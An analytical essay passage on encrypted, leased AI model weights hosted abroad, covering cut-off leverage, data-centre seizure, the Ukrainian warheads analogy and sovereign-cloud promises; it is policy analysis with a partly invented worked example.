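Damage to the company's reputation could cost it more than either. If it had 20 similar customers in other countries and four of them left for a year after seeing the cut-off, it would lose $292 million. A threat to refuse the key is therefore most credible from a company with few other customers to lose, or from a government that doesn't bear the company's losses, as in June, when Washington gave the order and Anthropic lost the sales.

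Investors may also consider this risk. FutureSearch, a forecaster, lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to about 78 per cent, reasoning that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice. Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order.

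Politicians abroad reacted within days. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, calling the order a "wake-up call". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told her that acting alone might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later.

Europeans were already worried before the order. In a January 2026 survey of 5,079 people across the European Union, reported in The European's *Europe launches ‘anti-kill switch’ cloud shield as Trump fears grip Brussels*, 86 per cent said a sudden American restriction on digital services shouldn't be ruled out. But not every government responded to the order by looking for other suppliers. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, notes that some leaders of the G7 rich democracies reportedly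 discussed a channel that would restore access for trusted partners. Strong statements from politicians don't mean that suppliers have lost customers yet, and replacing a supplier takes years.

### If country B takes the building

Suppose B's government sends soldiers into the operator's data centre and they keep the power on. Within an hour, the company in A stops issuing keys and renewing leases. The table covers the case where the leases had just been renewed and B hasn't broken the enclaves.

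| Lease | First day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | A working model for up to 24 hours | Servers and an encrypted file | Servers and an encrypted file |
| 90 days | A working model | A working model, with about 60 days left | Servers, an encrypted file and 90 days of answers |
| One year | A working model | A working model, with about 11 months left | Servers, an encrypted file and a year of answers |

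In every case B gets the machines immediately and can run open models on them for as long as they last. Encryption protects the model but not the investment in the data center. If B wants the chips more than the model, encryption gives it no reason not to seize the data center.

B's engineers have until the lease ends to extract the weights or the key. They normally can't attach a device to a server's memory while it runs, so they would need a software attack or a server that somebody had prepared earlier. A one-year lease gives them much more time than a one-day lease, and many servers to practise on.

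After the lease ends, the company can make B's loss of access permanent by deleting the key to B's copy. This works only if the company encrypts each site's copy with a different key. If a data centre in a third country had the same key, B could use a forged attestation to pose as a machine there and request the key. The company loses little by deleting the key, because it can encrypt and send a new copy if the two countries settle.

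The model's answers would also be useful to B for training an imitation. If the seized servers produced a billion tokens a day, B would have 30 billion after a month. After a year, though, even the original would be well behind the newest models.

A long lease therefore makes seizure more rewarding. B's hospitals and banks want one because it protects them from a sudden cut-off, but a year-long lease would also give B's soldiers a year to use the model and attack it. With a one-day lease, they would get little beyond the hardware. Either way, seizure would hurt B much as a cut-off would hurt the company, since other model owners would hesitate to send their keys to a country that had seized a data centre.

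### The Soviet warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but the keys were held elsewhere. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 long-range missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 smaller tactical weapons.

Ukraine's custody of the weapons was also incomplete. Many of the missile troops had sworn loyalty to Ukraine by mid-1992, but their top commanders remained under the old Soviet oath until early 1994. RFE/RL reports that some military hierarchies were still linked directly to Moscow in the first months of independence, and quotes a recollection that soldiers simply followed orders to send tactical weapons away. An operator in B whose technicians worked for the company in A would have a similar problem.

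Moscow kept the codes for the nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Blair (1993) wrote in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* that Russia had firm operational control of the missiles. Control of the bomber weapons was less clear, because Ukraine might have had physical possession of them, though they were probably still locked with Russian codes.

Ukraine had a veto on paper. Russia in Global Affairs quotes a December 1991 agreement under which Russia's president would decide on any use of the weapons "by agreement with" the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine also wanted a "blocking button" to enforce this, but in April 1992 the director of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told the country's leaders that nobody could add one without Russia's consent. The operator in B is in a stronger position than Ukraine was, because it can always cut the power.

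Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control vary with what counts as control. Blair thought Ukraine might bypass the locks rapidly if it seized the missiles intact, and could reprogram them to aim at Moscow within several months, provided Russia didn't intervene. Russian officers told Time that breaking the codes would take six months to a year. They had an interest in raising the alarm, and Time wrongly concluded that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power.

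Ukraine would have needed much longer to keep the weapons usable than to unlock them. Budjeryn cites Volodymyr Horbulin, a former national security adviser, who recalled that Ukraine lacked the time and money to make an arsenal that depended on Russian maintenance independent. Budjeryn and Sinovets (2018) report in *Denuclearization Again?* that a 1993 Ukrainian study estimated that building uranium enrichment would take five to seven years. They conclude that Ukraine had the skills to take control of parts of the arsenal but lacked the political desire to do so. Ukraine never made the attempt, so these estimates remain untested.

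Ukraine still got something for weapons it couldn't fire. In early 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk stopped sending tactical weapons to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying them. He resumed in April, after Russia agreed to let Ukraine verify their destruction. Ukraine struck a larger bargain in January 1994. According to Pifer's *The Trilateral Process*, it agreed to give up the strategic warheads in return for security assurances, compensation for the uranium in them, and American help with dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. The compensation was fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations and, under a secret annex, also covered the tactical weapons it had already handed over.

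Ukraine wanted binding security guarantees, but the United States would only restate commitments it had already made elsewhere. The parties signed these assurances in Budapest in December 1994, and the last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine's leverage ended when it gave up the weapons, but the assurances were useful only if Russia kept them afterwards.

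### Where the comparison fails

B can't trade the model away as Ukraine traded away its claim to the warheads. Russia and the United States wanted the warheads out of Ukraine, and once they were removed, Ukraine no longer had them. The company in A already has the original model and doesn't need the encrypted file back. If B has managed to read the weights, handing over a disk wouldn't prove that it had given them up, because it could have kept copies. B could only promise that it had no copy, and nobody could check.

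Copying also makes a single failure more serious. Unlocking one missile would have given Ukraine only that missile, but if B unlocks one server, it can copy the model to as many machines as it can find, and so can anyone B gives the model to.

Ukraine's warheads would have lost their value without regular upkeep by the country that made them, whereas model weights don't decay, although better models overtake them. But Moscow's control of the codes did not affect Ukraine from day to day, because nobody was using the weapons. The bank in B uses its model every hour, so the key gives its holder more leverage in a quarrel than the codes gave Moscow.

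Ukraine also faced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had no category for a country that "owned" nuclear weapons without controlling them. Keeping the weapons would have meant isolation and probably sanctions. No comparable treaty would penalise B for keeping a seized model.

### What sellers of sovereign AI promise

Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should control the models, computers and data it depends on. American cloud companies now sell products under this label, partly to calm fears that access could be cut off. Those fears grew in 2025, when Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Lawfare reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had suspended services to the court. According to Chavez, Microsoft later told the British Parliament that the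 court had chosen to disconnect Khan, then corrected that testimony. Microsoft had reportedly warned the court that it would lose the service unless it cut him off.

The dependence is widespread. Euronews (2026) reported a study that found defence agencies in 19 European countries using Microsoft's systems.

| Offer | Promise that bears on a cut-off | What an American order could still do |
|---|---|---|
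| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | EU residents operate it, under separate governance | Bind the American parent company |
| Microsoft's commitments in Europe | Contest suspension orders in court, and keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners | Stop the service if the challenge fails or takes too long |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | Runs with no connection to Google | Stop new versions and support |
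| US partnership with the United Arab Emirates | Continued access to American chips while the Emirates keep to security terms | Stop further chips, since the promise isn't law |

Microsoft says in *One year on* that its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission now legally bind it to contest any order to suspend cloud operations in Europe. It also has European partners that could keep customers' services running in a crisis. The Stack describes two such arrangements, Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, in which local companies operate Microsoft's cloud.

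A lawsuit takes time, though. Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied the same day. When it challenged the Pentagon's designation in March, it waited 17 days for a judge to temporarily block the designation. In the invented example, 17 days without the model would cost the operator $12.1 million.

The sellers also promise that customers can hold their own encryption keys. Those keys are useful against an American order to hand over records, because the provider can produce only encrypted files. But they don't decrypt the model, so a ministry could hold every key to its own documents and still lose access to the model it uses to process them.

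Many data centres abroad belong to American companies outright. If the company in A owned the building in B as well as the model, B would have neither custody nor the key. Its only veto would come from its authority over its own territory, which would let it regulate the building, cut off its electricity or seize it. The Emirates have a somewhat stronger position because G42, a local company, works with Microsoft under terms the two agreed in 2024. The American promise to the Emirates, which officials have called "ironclad", mainly commits Washington to supply chips and doesn't settle who controls the models running on them.

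Chavez argues that only Washington can limit its own power to order a cut-off. He proposes that it list the permitted reasons for one, give trusted partners notice and time to fix the problem, and keep essential services running even during a cut-off. Any later president could cancel such a promise unless Congress wrote it into law.

GPS suggests that a promise is stronger when the party making it gives up the ability to break it. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. A long lease binds a key holder in a similar way, even against its own government's orders. A government that wanted to keep its leverage might therefore forbid long leases as a condition of export.

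### More hosts or more dependence?

Locking the weights gives model owners a reason to place strong models in countries where they would never send a readable file. Google's trial of Gemini on customers' own servers already extends to fourteen allied countries. A locked copy puts B in a better position than an online service run from A, because B's data can stay in the country, B has machines that can run something else, and a lease gives B notice before access ends. A customer with a freshly renewed 90-day lease on Fable would have kept the model throughout the 19 days in June.

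The opposing argument is that a locked copy makes a country look independent and weakens its reason to become so. Staff learn the foreign model and programmers write software around it, so a substitute becomes harder to adopt each year. Nolan reports that the EU already relies on non-EU countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology. Locks might also reduce the supply of good substitutes, because developers who can sell abroad safely have less reason to publish their weights. That last effect is a guess, and competition from Chinese open models works against it.

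Europe has so far focused on who owns the provider. A law proposed in June 2026 would sort cloud and AI services into four levels, and the strictest would require a supply chain free of foreign interference. Chavez objects that a European-owned service may still run on American chips and models, so a change of owner doesn't remove the switch. He is right about the chips, but he may underrate ownership, since a European company doesn't have to obey an American order as directly as Amazon does.

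For a country without a leading developer, a locked copy on a long lease is better protection against a cut-off than an online service, but it could leave the country dependent on the developer if it stops investing in alternatives. In the worked example, getting the substitute running nine days sooner saves $6.3 million, while raising its value from 70 to 95 per cent saves $20 million. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the largest American ones, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the cost. If the gap is that small, the company in A would have little leverage over B even with a lock that never failed.
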